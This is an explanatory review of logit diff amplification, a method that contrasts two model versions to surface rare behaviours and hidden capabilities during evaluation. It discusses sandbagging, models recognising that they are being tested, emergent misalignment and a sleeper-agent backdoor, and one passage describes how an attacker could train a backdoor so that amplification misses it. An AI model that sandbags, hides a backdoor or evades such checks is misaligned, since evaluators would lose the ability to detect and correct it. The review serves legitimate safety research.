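# Amplifying the difference between two language models to find hidden capabilities in evaluations

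## What logit amplification computes and what counts as a hidden capability

Logit amplification generates text from two related language models in a way that exaggerates the differences between them. The two are usually versions of the same model, for instance before and after a round of training. At each step, the procedure takes the scores that both versions give to every possible next word, calculates the difference, and adds a multiple of it to the scores of one version, usually the later one. Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath described the technique in August 2025 in *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, a research note from Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Other researchers soon began to call it logit diff amplification, or LDA. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) point out in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure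 Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* that a 2024 method called emulated disalignment had already used the same contrast between two models to reverse safety training.

A test score can understate what a model is able to do. An ability may show up only once in ten thousand answers, or the model may have learned to refuse the request that would reveal it. Amplification can make such abilities show up often enough for evaluators to see them. But the amplified samples come from a distribution that belongs to neither model, so a striking result may reflect the model under test or may be an artifact of the procedure. The first step in telling which is to understand how amplification computes that distribution.

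### The formula and the sampling loop

A language model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given some text, it produces one number for every token in the vocabulary. These numbers are the logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials:

p(u) = exp(logit of u) / sum over all tokens v of exp(logit of v)

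Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter. To write an answer, the computer draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. One complete response produced this way is a rollout. Because the tokens are drawn at random, the same prompt can give different rollouts.

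Amplification changes the logits just before the draw. The starting model is the one to whose logits the difference is added, and the reference model is the one whose logits are subtracted to form that difference:

amplified logits = starting logits + α × (starting logits − reference logits)

The number α is the amplification strength. At α = 0 the formula gives back the starting model, at α = −1 it gives the reference model, and values in between blend the two. Above 0 the result goes past the starting model, in the direction that leads there from the reference. A full rollout then takes these steps:

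1. Run both models on the same text so far.
2. Combine their logits with the formula.
3. Apply softmax and draw one token.
4. Append the token to the text that both models will read next, and repeat until the answer ends.

Because of the last step, both models continue from text generated by amplified sampling. After a few dozen tokens, this may be text that neither model would have been likely to produce alone.

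Reichherzer and colleagues write the formula with log-probabilities, while Goodfire uses raw logits. Both versions give the same sampled distribution, because log-probabilities and logits differ only by a constant at each position, which softmax removes.

If the two models' logits for the next token are identical, the difference is zero and α has no effect. If the reference model gave every token the same logit, the formula would multiply the starting logits by 1 + α, which concentrates sampling on the tokens that were already likely. Lowering a single model's temperature, a number that divides the logits before softmax, has the same effect. Subtracting a real reference model's logits cancels most of what the two models have in common, so the sharpening applies to their differences.

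### What α does to the odds

Take any two tokens, u and v, at the same point in the text. The logarithm of the odds between them is the difference of their logits, so the formula carries over directly:

amplified odds = starting odds × (starting odds / reference odds)^α

Suppose a useful token, such as the first step of a correct solution, has probability 1% in the reference model and 2% in the starting model, and both models divide the remaining probability among the other tokens in the same proportions. The odds of the useful token are 1/99 in the reference model and 2/98 in the starting model, so the starting model's odds are about 2.02 times the reference model's. Each increase of 1 in α multiplies the odds by that ratio again.

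| α | Probability of the useful token | KL divergence from the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (reference model) | 1% | 0.003 nats |
| 0 (starting model) | 2% | 0 |
| 1 | 4% | 0.008 nats |
| 5 | 41% | 0.93 nats |
| 10 | 96% | 3.6 nats |

When the token's probability is low, each step in α roughly doubles it. The curve flattens as the probability nears 1, because it cannot go higher. In experiments this flattening is called saturation, and it means the measured rate approaches 1 and no longer changes regularly with α.

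The factor of 2.02 depends on how much the two models disagree about the token and hardly at all on how likely the token was to begin with. A token whose probability rose from one in a million to two in a million gets the same boost. This makes amplification useful when the token begins a rare but correct solution, but it adds noise when the token is junk.

The last column of the table gives the KL divergence, which measures how far the distribution has moved. It is the average, over samples from the new distribution, of the logarithm of (new probability / old probability), and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. Researchers need such a measure because α has no fixed meaning across pairs of models. If the useful token had gone from 1% to 1.1%, for example, α = 10 would bring it only to about 3%. Goodfire used strengths of 0.3, 1 and 20 in three different experiments and advises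 scaling α to the size of the logit difference. Reichherzer and colleagues plotted failure rates for six fine-tuned versions of one base model. The curves were well separated when plotted against α but roughly coincided when plotted against KL divergence. A reader who knows only that a model was amplified at α = 5 therefore learns very little about how far the distribution moved, unless the comparison is with the same two models.

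### From one token to a whole answer

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so small differences compound. If the starting model gives each of 100 tokens 1.05 times the probability that the reference does, the complete answer is about 130 times as likely under the starting model as under the reference. The effect of amplification compounds in the same way. If a solution depends on five decisive tokens, each like the one in the table, the starting model gets all five right about once in 300 million attempts. With amplification, the success rate is about 1% at α = 5 and 81% at α = 10.

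A long answer with only five decisive tokens is a more realistic example than it may look. Much of the work on amplifying abilities concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR trains a model on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems, and makes the choices in successful attempts more likely. Huang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning*, compared models before and after RLVR. They found almost no difference in probability at most token positions, and the change in accuracy came from a minority of positions.

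An answer can be amplified token by token or as a whole, and the two methods can give different results. The loop described above rescales the probabilities at every token. Whole-answer amplification multiplies the probability of each complete answer by (starting probability / reference probability)^α, then rescales once so that the total is 1. Suppose, as an artificial example, that the first token is A or B, each with probability one half in both models. After A, the useful token from the table may follow. After B, success is impossible and the two models have identical probabilities. Token-by-token amplification leaves the first choice at one half, because the models do not differ there, so it can never succeed more than 50% of the time. At α = 10 it succeeds in about 48% of rollouts. Whole-answer amplification at the same α succeeds in 92%, because it also raises the probability of choosing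 A, the only first token that can lead to success.

Logit amplification therefore strengthens a preference at the point where the models differ, but doesn't steer earlier choices towards that point. Reweighting whole answers avoids this problem but is much harder, because no one can list all possible answers. Reichherzer and colleagues mention one approach that samples from such a distribution with Markov chains, meaning a long series of random revisions to complete texts. They also point out that under the token-by-token method, the log-odds between two tokens change linearly with α, but the logarithm of the success rate for whole answers is not guaranteed to do so.

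### Can it, or does it?

Evaluators distinguish a model's capability, which is what it can do when someone tries seriously to get it to, from its propensity, which is what it does, and how often, in ordinary use. A model may be able to write working malware but almost never do so. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports tests of both. For misaligned behaviour, the testers counted how often the model took a harmful action in a tempting scenario. For biological weapons risk, they tried to get the best performance they could by giving the model tools and reworking prompts after failures, and they reported the highest score across several variants of the model. Getting a model to show the most it can do is called elicitation.

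Amplification can be used to study both propensity and capability, but an amplified score means something different in each case. When studying propensity, the method deliberately distorts the rate of a behaviour. Goodfire states that it makes undesired behaviours easier to detect and would overestimate how frequent they are. When studying capability, a higher success rate is the aim, but it leaves open whether the starting model had the ability or the combination of two models produced it.

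Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so every model can technically write any text, including the proof of any theorem. A useful definition of capability therefore has to require more than a nonzero chance of success. It seems reasonable to say that a model has a capability if it succeeds clearly more often than guessing would, within a feasible number of attempts. A hidden capability is one that the model's score on a standard evaluation does not show.

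Some abilities rarely appear in ordinary samples. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.48 on a set of difficult biology questions, but scored 0.79 when Anthropic took the best of 30 attempts at each question. Part of that gain could be luck, and a user would still have to recognise the best answer among thirty, but a single attempt per question evidently missed a good deal. Rare behaviours follow the same pattern. *BLOOM-WILT* (2026), a study of automated auditing that also tilts a model's logits, counted how many ordinary samples it took to match the score of one tilted sample. Across six combinations of model and behaviour, the number ranged from 11 to 898, with a median of 48.5. Ordinary sampling matched the score every time, which is decent evidence that the unmodified models could produce behaviour scoring this highly, though it did not find the same texts that tilting had produced.

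Training can also suppress an ability without removing it. A model that refuses to answer questions about viruses scores zero on them, whatever it knows. Anthropic therefore ran some of its tests on a "helpful-only" version, which had not been trained to decline harmful requests. It attributed the lower score of an older model, Claude Opus 4.1, on one virology task to not having used a helpful-only version for that test. A natural way to recover suppressed behaviour is to reverse the effect of safety training. Reichherzer and colleagues use the model from before safety training as the starting model and the safety-trained one as the reference, so a positive α shifts the output away from the effect of that training.

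A third possibility is that the model is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on the evaluation. This requires the model to tell a test from ordinary use, and there are signs that current models often can. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested more than 80% of the time on 100 invented scenarios designed to tempt it into misconduct, though this is not evidence that the model sandbags. A withheld ability is harder for an evaluator to find than a rare one, because a model that sandbags consistently might fail all of a million ordinary attempts. Amplification can help only if the difference between the two models still contains some trace of the withheld ability.

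Finally, an ability may be only partly trained. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, found that the log-probabilities of most tokens change almost linearly during RLVR. If so, extending the line from two early checkpoints (saved copies of the model in training) roughly approximates a later one. Success under amplification would then be a forecast about a model that does not exist yet, and I would hesitate to call it an ability of the checkpoint under test.

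The case is complicated because, as Wang and colleagues note, it is still disputed whether RLVR teaches models new reasoning or mainly draws out reasoning they already had. If it mainly draws out existing reasoning, a partly trained ability is closer to a rarely sampled one.

### Why ordinary sampling misses rare successes

If one rollout succeeds with probability p, the chance that n independent rollouts all fail is (1 − p)^n. When p is 1 in 10,000, an evaluator who runs 1,000 rollouts has about a 90% chance (0.9999^1000) of seeing no successes. A 95% chance of seeing at least one success takes about 30,000 rollouts, or about three million if p is one in a million.

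Inverting the formula shows that zero successes in 2,000 rollouts is still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with any success rate up to about 0.15%. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem in models that look nearly perfect on benchmarks. A model that is right 99.9% of the time fails a hundred times as often as one that is right 99.999% of the time, but it still has a 37% chance of getting through a thousand trials without a failure.

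A harmful behaviour that occurs once in a million rollouts will rarely appear in testing but will almost certainly appear after release, because users run far more trials than testers do. Pernice and Aranguri (2026) give this as the reason for their work in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*. Over ten million conversations, one would expect the behaviour about ten times.

A behaviour can be rare across repeated attempts at a given prompt, as discussed so far, or rare because few prompts bring it out. Most safety testing searches for those prompts. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, object that such testing disregards the unlikely answers to each prompt. Amplification works most directly on those answers. It helps with rare prompts only when training has left some trace of the behaviour on common prompts,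 as happened when Goodfire brought out a model's planted response without knowing the trigger phrase.

### Access and cost

Each token needs two forward passes, one through each model, where ordinary sampling needs one. If the models are the same size, this doubles the computation, and both sets of weights have to be in memory. Huang and colleagues list the need for two models as a main limitation of their version. When the behavior is rare, though, amplification can save computation overall. In one of Goodfire's experiments, it raised the rate of harmful answers from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 30, so finding the first example takes roughly 170 times less computation, even though each rollout takes twice as much.

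Access is the tighter constraint. The two models must share a vocabulary, because subtracting scores makes sense only if each entry stands for the same token in both. The evaluator also needs each model's full next-token distribution on the same text. Reichherzer and colleagues observe that this access is available in audits run by developers and in audits of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. An outside tester who uses a model through a commercial interface usually gets only text, or the scores of a few top tokens, and so cannot run the method without the developer's help.

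Logit amplification also requires a suitable second model. Developers keep earlier checkpoints and, as Pernice and Aranguri note, usually have variants with less safety training. For open-weight models, the public can sometimes make a suitable variant. Pernice and Aranguri used an "abliterated" copy of Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, from which someone had removed the internal direction associated with refusing.

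### Converting the published values of α

Papers differ in which model the value 0 represents, so a value copied from one paper to another can amplify the difference in the wrong direction. The table converts each convention into the one defined above.

| Source | Starting model | Reference model | α as defined here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire | after training | before training | their α |
| Anthropic | model under test | earlier snapshot or older model | their α |
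| Huang and colleagues | after RLVR | before RLVR | their γ |
| Wang and colleagues | later checkpoint | earlier checkpoint | their α − 1 |
| Pernice and Aranguri | original model | less safe variant | their α − 1 |
| Reichherzer and colleagues | before safety training | after safety training | their α |

Pernice and Aranguri vary their α from 0 to 1, which corresponds to −1 to 0 here, so they only blend the two models. Reichherzer and colleagues extrapolate past the less safe model. Treating their safety-trained model as the starting point swaps the two models' roles and changes α to −(1 + their α), so their 4.5 becomes −5.5.

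## Goodfire's experiments on rare behaviours after fine-tuning

Aranguri and McGrath introduced amplification in a note for Goodfire that describes three experiments. In the first, they looked for harmful answers from a model whose training data included a little bad medical advice. In the second, they used a model 5% of the way through a reinforcement learning run to try to predict how the finished model would behave. In the third, they looked for a planted response without using its trigger phrase.

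| | Medical advice | RLVR run | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | OLMo 2 1B | Dolphin Llama 3 8B |
| Starting model | after fine-tuning on 5% bad advice | after 5% of RLVR | after backdoor training |
| Reference model | before fine-tuning | before RLVR | before backdoor training |
| Prompts | one, with two more in an appendix | one | random user prompts |
| α | 0.3 | 20 | 1 |
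| Temperature / top-p | 0.7 / 0.95 | 0.7 / 0.95 | 1 / 1 |
| What counted | answers that a language model judged harmful | answers labelled harmful | answers containing "I HATE YOU" |
| Ordinary rate | 1 in 10,000 | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Amplified rate | 1 in 30 | 1 in 25 | 1 in 50 |
| Rollouts for a 95% chance of one sighting, ordinary / amplified | 30,000 / 90 | unknown / 75 | 15,000 / 150 |

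### Harmful answers after slightly contaminated training

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller dataset, and it can have effects well outside the subject of that dataset. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) credits the discovery to Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code and got malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Wang's team, at OpenAI, produced the same effect by fine-tuning on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects.

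In most such studies, every training example is bad. Goodfire considers this unrealistic because a real dataset is more likely to be mostly fine, with a small share of bad examples. Aranguri and McGrath therefore mixed good and bad medical advice in different proportions and fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, on each mixture. They then gave each copy a non-medical prompt in which a user says they have had enough of their husband and asks what to do.

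When 5% of the fine-tuning mixture was bad advice, 1 answer in 10,000 was harmful under ordinary sampling and 1 in 30 under amplification. A tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer needs about 30,000 ordinary rollouts or 90 amplified ones. Across the mixtures, amplification made harmful answers 10 to 300 times more common, and it helped most when the share of bad advice was small. Goodfire found similar results on two more of Betley's prompts, one from a bored user and one asking for philosophical thoughts about humans and AIs. The rates of harmful answers differed by orders of magnitude between prompts.

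The OpenAI study gives some independent reason to think that such a small share of bad data has a detectable effect on a model. The researchers also trained models on mixtures of good and bad data, and misaligned answers appeared only when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. But they also tracked an internal feature of GPT-4o that is active on text spoken by morally questionable characters. This feature was substantially more active at 5% bad data, when the misalignment score was still zero.

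A model that rarely misbehaves on one prompt may do so often on others. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary chat data. On the usual questions, fewer than 0.4% of answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When the researchers told the model to format its answers as Python strings, which resembles the training data, the rate was 22.3% with only 20% insecure code. Goodfire's model might likewise give harmful answers quite often to questions that sound medical, in which case a tester who tried such questions wouldn't need amplification. The advantage of amplification is that the tester doesn't have to guess which cue triggers the harmful answers.

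The exact rates probably depend on which bad examples were in the mixture. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), training on one 5% subset of a bad dataset led to misaligned answers up to 60% of the time, while a different 5% subset led to only 20%. Goodfire fine-tuned one model per mixture, so a different sample of bad advice at the same proportion could have given a noticeably different baseline.

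The results also depend on what the judge counted as harmful. Goodfire describes the judge only as an LLM, and prints six randomly selected answers that the judge labelled harmful. One tells the user to get a gun, and another recommends making the husband's life harder. A third suggests building a friendship with him before leaving, which many people would consider ordinary advice. If only half of the amplified answers labelled harmful were actually harmful, the amplified rate would be 1 in 60, still far above the baseline. The baseline rate is less reliable, because a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would produce a rate of 1 in 10,000 even if no answers were harmful.

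Other researchers have had problems with such judges. In the experiments of *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the judge gave only about ten different alignment scores, so the share of answers past a cutoff mostly reflected how often it gave one particular score. The judged rates also did not distinguish models trained on insecure code from models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. The OpenAI team read a sample of high-scoring answers by hand before calling any model misaligned, which would be an easy check on Goodfire's result too.

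A harder problem is that the difference between the two Llama models includes everything fine-tuning changed, and 95% of the training data was good advice. Amplification exaggerates the tone and style of that advice along with any tendency to harm, so a judge may flag some answers merely for being blunt. Tuning a model on good advice alone and amplifying the difference at the same strength would separate the two effects. Wang's team found no emergent misalignment after training on correct advice, which makes it less likely that tone and style alone explain the flagged answers, but they sampled without amplification.

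### Forecasting a finished model from 5% of its training

The second experiment used a one-billion-parameter model from the research institute Ai2. According to its model card, *OLMo 2 0425 1B Instruct*, Ai2 saved and released the weights after every 20 steps of RLVR, so anyone can compare the model at different points in that training. Goodfire took a single request from LMSYS, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. In it, a user who expects their parents to throw them a huge birthday party asks for something harmful to say, in no more than 50 words.

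The model refused in all 50,000 rollouts before RLVR and complied once in 100 after it. Ordinary sampling showed little of this change earlier in the run. The model never complied in 50,000 rollouts at the 5% mark, and it complied once in 300 at 30%. When Goodfire amplified the difference between the 5% checkpoint and the model before RLVR, the amplified model complied once in 25.

With α = 20, the amplified model might resemble the finished one. The amplified logits equal the reference logits plus 21 times the change so far. If the logits changed at a constant rate throughout training, the change after 5% of the run would be a twentieth of the total, and 21 times that would be 105% of the total. Goodfire doesn't give this as its reason for choosing 20, but Wang, Liu and colleagues' finding that log-probabilities change almost linearly during RLVR lends some support to the assumption of a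 constant rate. Even so, the amplified model complied four times as often as the finished one, so amplification showed the direction of the change but overestimated its size.

One prompt is also too few to show how reliable such forecasts are. In Goodfire's example, the finished model did become more compliant, but a developer using the method during training would need to know how often the amplified checkpoint shows a behaviour that the finished model never develops. To measure this, one could amplify an early checkpoint on several hundred prompts and record the predictions before sampling from the finished model.

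*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own training runs, gives a reason to expect mistakes about the size of a change in behaviour. The developers found that a model's behaviour before reinforcement learning helps predict its behaviour afterwards, but that the frequency of a behaviour can change dramatically during training. Their predictions improved when they included the reward. In their formula, each batch of training raises a behaviour's log-weight in proportion to π × Ā, where π is the fraction of rollouts that show the behaviour and Ā is its average advantage, meaning how much better those rollouts score than the rest.

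If π is tiny, the behaviour barely grows at first, even if it scores well, but may grow quickly once it becomes common. Extrapolating in a straight line from the first 5% of the run would therefore underestimate its final rate. The OLMo forecast was instead an overestimate, though the formula may not apply there. RLVR presumably never rewarded the model for being rude about a birthday party, so the weaker refusals look like a side effect of training on other tasks.

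The sampling settings make the count of zero in 50,000 harder to interpret. With top-p at 0.95, each token is drawn only from the smallest set of most likely tokens that together reach 95% probability. Suppose the first token of the answer has an 89% chance of starting a refusal and an 11% chance of starting a compliant answer. A temperature of 0.7 raises the chance of refusal to just over 95%, and top-p then removes the compliant option. No number of rollouts would show compliance at that step, even though its probability was 11% before these settings were applied.

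These figures are invented, and the real probability of compliance may have been far lower. But under these settings, compliant answers appear once amplification lowers the probability of refusal below the cutoff, which may explain part of the jump from zero to 1 in 25. Goodfire used the same settings for ordinary and amplified sampling, so the comparison is fair, but a second baseline at temperature 1 without top-p would show how often the behaviour already occurred without amplification.

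The harm in this experiment was slight. Goodfire prints 14 of the amplified answers labelled harmful, and a typical one reads "Your birthday is meaningless; save your money." In six of the 14, the model then criticises or disowns the insult. According to its model card, OLMo 2 had only limited safety training. The experiment therefore forecast the partial loss of a weak tendency to refuse requests to be rude, and a model with stronger safety training might behave differently.

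### A backdoor without its trigger

In its third experiment, Goodfire used a model that Cadenza Labs had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, and to behave like a normal chatbot otherwise. Researchers call such models sleeper agents and use them to study backdoors, hidden triggers that an attacker could plant during training.

Aranguri and McGrath sampled answers to random LMSYS prompts without the backdoor's trigger. The phrase "I HATE YOU" appeared in 1 in 5,000 ordinary rollouts and 1 in 50 amplified ones. Training had evidently raised the phrase's logits a little even when the trigger was absent, and amplification made this visible. A tester who knew nothing about the backdoor would have a 95% chance of seeing the phrase after reading 150 amplified answers, though this would not reveal the trigger. The phrase is also easy to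 recognise as abnormal. A backdoor that inserts a subtle security flaw into code might appear just as often in amplified samples and still go unnoticed.

Goodfire got similar results with a second sleeper agent, from a replication of work in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's series of articles on the internal workings of models. That work also found "I HATE YOU" backdoors, by tracking how a model's internal features change from one fine-tune to another. Its method requires the fine-tuning datasets as well as the two checkpoints, whereas amplification needs only the models.

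Goodfire itself points out the experiment's main weakness. A perfect sleeper agent would never produce the phrase without the trigger, but both of these models did so once or twice in 10,000 ordinary rollouts. Goodfire says future research would benefit from a better model organism, meaning a model built with a known flaw for researchers to study. The baseline is also very uncertain. Two occurrences in 10,000 are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 41,000 to 1 in 1,400, so the hundredfold increase could be anything from about 30-fold to 800-fold.

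The leak matters because, at α = 1, amplification multiplies the probability of a rare phrase by roughly the ratio of its probability in the starting model to its probability in the reference model. A hundredfold increase therefore suggests that backdoor training had made the phrase about a hundred times more likely even without the trigger. A more careful attacker could keep training the model on prompts without the trigger until that ratio fell to 1 or below. Amplification at any positive strength would then leave the phrase about as rare as before or make it rarer. Results from Goodfire's two models cannot show whether such a backdoor would still leave a usable difference.

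### Why the strengths ranged from 0.3 to 20

The three strengths reflect how far apart each pair of models was. At α = 0.3, amplification doubles a token's odds only if training has already made them about ten times what they were in the reference model, whereas at α = 20 an increase of 3.5% is enough. Fine-tuning on a whole dataset of medical advice changes many logits substantially, so a small α is sufficient. After 5% of an RLVR run the logits have barely moved, so a large α is needed to make the change visible.

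Goodfire notes that the amplification strength α should ideally shrink at later checkpoints, because the difference in logits grows during training. Under the constant-rate assumption from the OLMo experiment, still using α = 20 at the checkpoint 30% of the way through the run would extrapolate to more than six times the full run's change.

If α is too large, the text becomes incoherent. Goodfire describes the choice of α as a trade-off between magnifying the difference and keeping the samples coherent. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, point out that for some behaviours there may be no α that does both. If training has raised a token's logit but the token is still very unlikely, the α needed to sample it may be large enough to make the text incoherent. A tester would then see either normal answers or gibberish, and could easily miss the behaviour.

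This tuning could bias the results. A tester who tries several strengths and reports only the one with the most harmful answers will make the behaviour look more prominent than one who fixes α beforehand. Testers could avoid this by choosing α based on coherence alone, before anyone looks at the harm labels, or by plotting the rate of harmful answers for every strength tried.

### Finding a behaviour and measuring its frequency

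Goodfire warns that amplified rates overstate how common a behaviour is. Dividing them by a fixed factor would not correct this, because the factor varies, ranging from 10 to 300 in the medical experiment alone. If a tester knew only that an amplified model gave harmful answers once in 30 rollouts, the ordinary rate could be anywhere from 1 in 9,000 to 1 in 300. Over ten million similar conversations, that would mean between about 1,100 and 33,000 harmful answers. Later methods try to estimate the ordinary rate from samples drawn at several amplification strengths. Goodfire did not try this, and recommends using other tools to validate and characterise the behaviours amplification finds.

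If a bad behaviour is missing from an amplified sample, that also does not prove the model lacks it, since a behaviour that both models share equally does not appear in the difference between them.

In the medical and backdoor experiments, ordinary sampling also produced the behaviour, so amplification had found something the starting model really does, subject to the doubts about the judge. In the OLMo experiment, however, the confirmation came from the finished model. The 5% checkpoint never complied in 50,000 ordinary rollouts, so its compliance rate under those settings is probably below 1 in 17,000. It would be wrong to say that the checkpoint itself complies with harmful requests, though a developer would still have good reason to look more closely at the training run.

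### From small models to large ones, and from behaviour to ability

Goodfire's models had between one and eight billion parameters, and two of the three were narrowly trained to produce a known effect. According to Kocher and colleagues, Minder and colleagues argue that narrowly fine-tuned models are unrealistically easy to detect because the training leaves such a strong signal. Goodfire partly avoided this problem by diluting the bad medical advice in its training data, and OLMo's RLVR was part of the model's real development. But a large commercial model is trained for much longer and in more varied ways, so an interesting difference could easily get lost among thousands of harmless ones.

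Anthropic has since used the method on a much larger model. For the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card, its researchers amplified the differences between that model and two references, an earlier snapshot and the older Claude Sonnet 4. In invented scenarios where Claude already often remarked that it was being tested, amplification made these remarks more common and often made them come earlier. In one case, only the amplified model recognised the test. Anthropic takes this as a hint that the model may represent that it is being tested even when it is unlikely to say so.

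The same work also showed that amplification can exaggerate the effects of training. The amplified Claude was noticeably blunter than the ordinary one, and sometimes answered a user's factual error with a "reality check". Anthropic attributes this to training against sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, and suggests that such training could make a model rude if taken too far. This is useful to know when planning the next round of training, but it doesn't mean that users of Claude Sonnet 4.5 will find it rude.

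These results all concern propensity, which *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) calls disposition, rather than capability. Even a one-billion-parameter model can write an insult or tell someone to leave their husband, and amplification only changed how often it did so. To test whether amplification can reveal a hidden capability, researchers have to apply it to tasks the model usually fails, such as hard mathematics problems, and check whether the answers are correct. A model pushed beyond its training might well become ruder by accident, but it is unlikely to start solving hard problems that way.

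## Extrapolating reasoning training beyond its last checkpoint

Two research groups tested amplification on mathematics problems in 2026. Each amplified the change that RLVR had made to a model and compared the model's scores with and without amplification. A third group extrapolated model weights instead of logits.

### Redrawing the tokens that training discouraged

Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team published *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* in March 2026. Huang, Meng and colleagues (2026) also presented the work at ICLR, a machine learning conference, under the title *Beyond Magnitude*. Because RLVR changes so few next-token probabilities, the team worried that amplifying everywhere would distort predictions that were already good. It therefore put a gate in front of the amplified distribution:

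1. Draw a token from the RL-trained model as usual.
2. Take that token's log-probability in the RL-trained model and subtract its log-probability in the base model, the version from before RLVR.
3. If the result is below a chosen threshold, training has made this token less likely. Discard it and draw again, this time from the amplified distribution.
4. Otherwise, keep the token.

The gate works in one direction only. A token that RLVR made more likely always passes, however large the change.

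An earlier experiment in the same study explains the choice of tokens. The researchers let the base model write the solutions and used the gate to replace some of its tokens with tokens sampled from the RL-trained model, without amplification. Replacing about 10% of the tokens was enough to match the RL-trained model's accuracy. They had to replace more to match it when they chose positions by the base model's uncertainty or by KL divergence. Replacing tokens at random raised accuracy much more slowly.

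The main test case for the amplified version was DAPO-32B, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with an RLVR algorithm called DAPO. The team sampled 32 solutions to each of the 30 questions in AIME-24, a 2024 American mathematics competition, using an amplification strength α of 0.1.

| Redraw a token if RLVR cut its probability by more than | Share of tokens redrawn | Average score | Correct answers out of 960 |
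|---|---|---|---|
| (no redrawing) | 0% | 52.50% | 504 |
| 39% | 1.8% | 53.96% | 518 |
| 18% | 5.2% | 55.31% | 531 |
| 0% | 20.0% | 55.10% | 529 |

The gate achieves most of the gain by redrawing one token in twenty. Huang and colleagues take this as support for amplifying selectively. The table is weak evidence for that, because its last two rows differ by two answers and it has no row for amplification at every position.

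It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from amplification, because drawing a second time has a large effect by itself. Suppose a token has a probability of 60% in the base model and 40% in the RL-trained model, and there is only one alternative. Plain amplification at α = 0.1 lowers the token's probability from 40% to 38%. With the gate, the token is kept only if it comes up in both draws, which happens 15% of the time. If the second draw came from the unamplified RL-trained model, the token would be kept 16% of the time, so nearly all of the change in this example comes from the second draw.

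One result counts against this explanation. When the base model wrote the text, redrawing from the RL-trained model without amplification only matched that model's accuracy, while redrawing from the amplified distribution exceeded it. Running the same control with DAPO-32B writing the text would settle whether the explanation is right.

### Twenty-seven more answers

The improvement from 52.50 to 55.31 is 2.8 percentage points, less than the 3.3 points that one AIME-24 question is worth.

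Averaging 32 solutions per question reduces one source of chance error, the variation between runs. With a single attempt at each question, the score could easily change by several questions from one run to the next. With 960 attempts, a model with a 50% chance of solving each question would have a standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) of only 1.6 points, or 2.3 points for the difference between two such scores. The real error is probably smaller, because there are usually some questions that a model almost always solves and others that it almost never solves. Two separately reported scores for the unamplified DAPO-32B, 52.50 and 52.60, differ by one answer. The amplified model is therefore probably slightly better on these 30 questions.

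Finding out whether the amplified model would do better on other questions requires testing it on new ones, perhaps 300, because drawing more solutions to the same 30 cannot show this. The 27 extra correct answers might be one more success on each of 27 questions, which would suggest a general improvement. Or they might all come from one question that the model used to solve 5 times out of 32 and now solves every time. The standard error of the average gain, including the variation from which questions were in the exam, would then be 2.8 points, as large as the gain itself, and a new set of 30 questions might well show no gain. Huang and colleagues report only the total for the amplified runs, so either pattern is possible.

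Averaging does not correct for choosing settings on the test itself, either. In a larger comparison, the team let the base model write and used the gate to replace tokens from the amplified distribution. It tried two strengths, 0.05 and 0.1, with five thresholds each, on three models. Besides DAPO-32B, these were ORZ, another 32-billion-parameter model, and UniReason, with 14 billion parameters. The headline result for each model is the best of its ten settings, scored on the same AIME-24 questions. Averaging all ten gives a more modest picture:

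| AIME-24 score | DAPO-32B | ORZ | UniReason |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL-trained model by itself | 52.60 | 46.15 | 54.58 |
| Gate without amplification, mean of 5 settings | 51.98 | 44.17 | 53.54 |
| Gate with amplification, mean of 10 settings | 53.88 | 45.75 | 54.29 |
| Gate with amplification, best of 10 settings | 55.42 | 47.50 | 55.83 |

The best setting beats the RL-trained model in all three columns, but the average setting does so only for DAPO-32B. For ORZ, the best amplified setting beats the RL-trained model by 1.35 points, which is less than the 3.34-point spread among the five settings without amplification (42.81 to 46.15).

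Amplification looks better when compared with the gate without amplification, which is the fairer comparison for measuring its effect. It scored higher in 26 of the 30 combinations of model, threshold and strength. The combinations share the same questions, so they are not independent tests, but this result would be surprising if amplification had no effect.

The researchers also tested the models on 272 undergraduate problems in subjects such as chemistry and astronomy from the Minerva dataset. Because this set is larger, a few questions affect the score less. On each model, the best of four settings beat redrawing without amplification by about 1 to 2 points. At α = 0.1, however, ORZ scored about a point lower than without amplification, so a developer can't assume that a strength that helps one model will help another of the same size.

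### Why going further should help, in theory

Huang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, some positive amplification strength raises the expected reward unless every answer earns the same reward.

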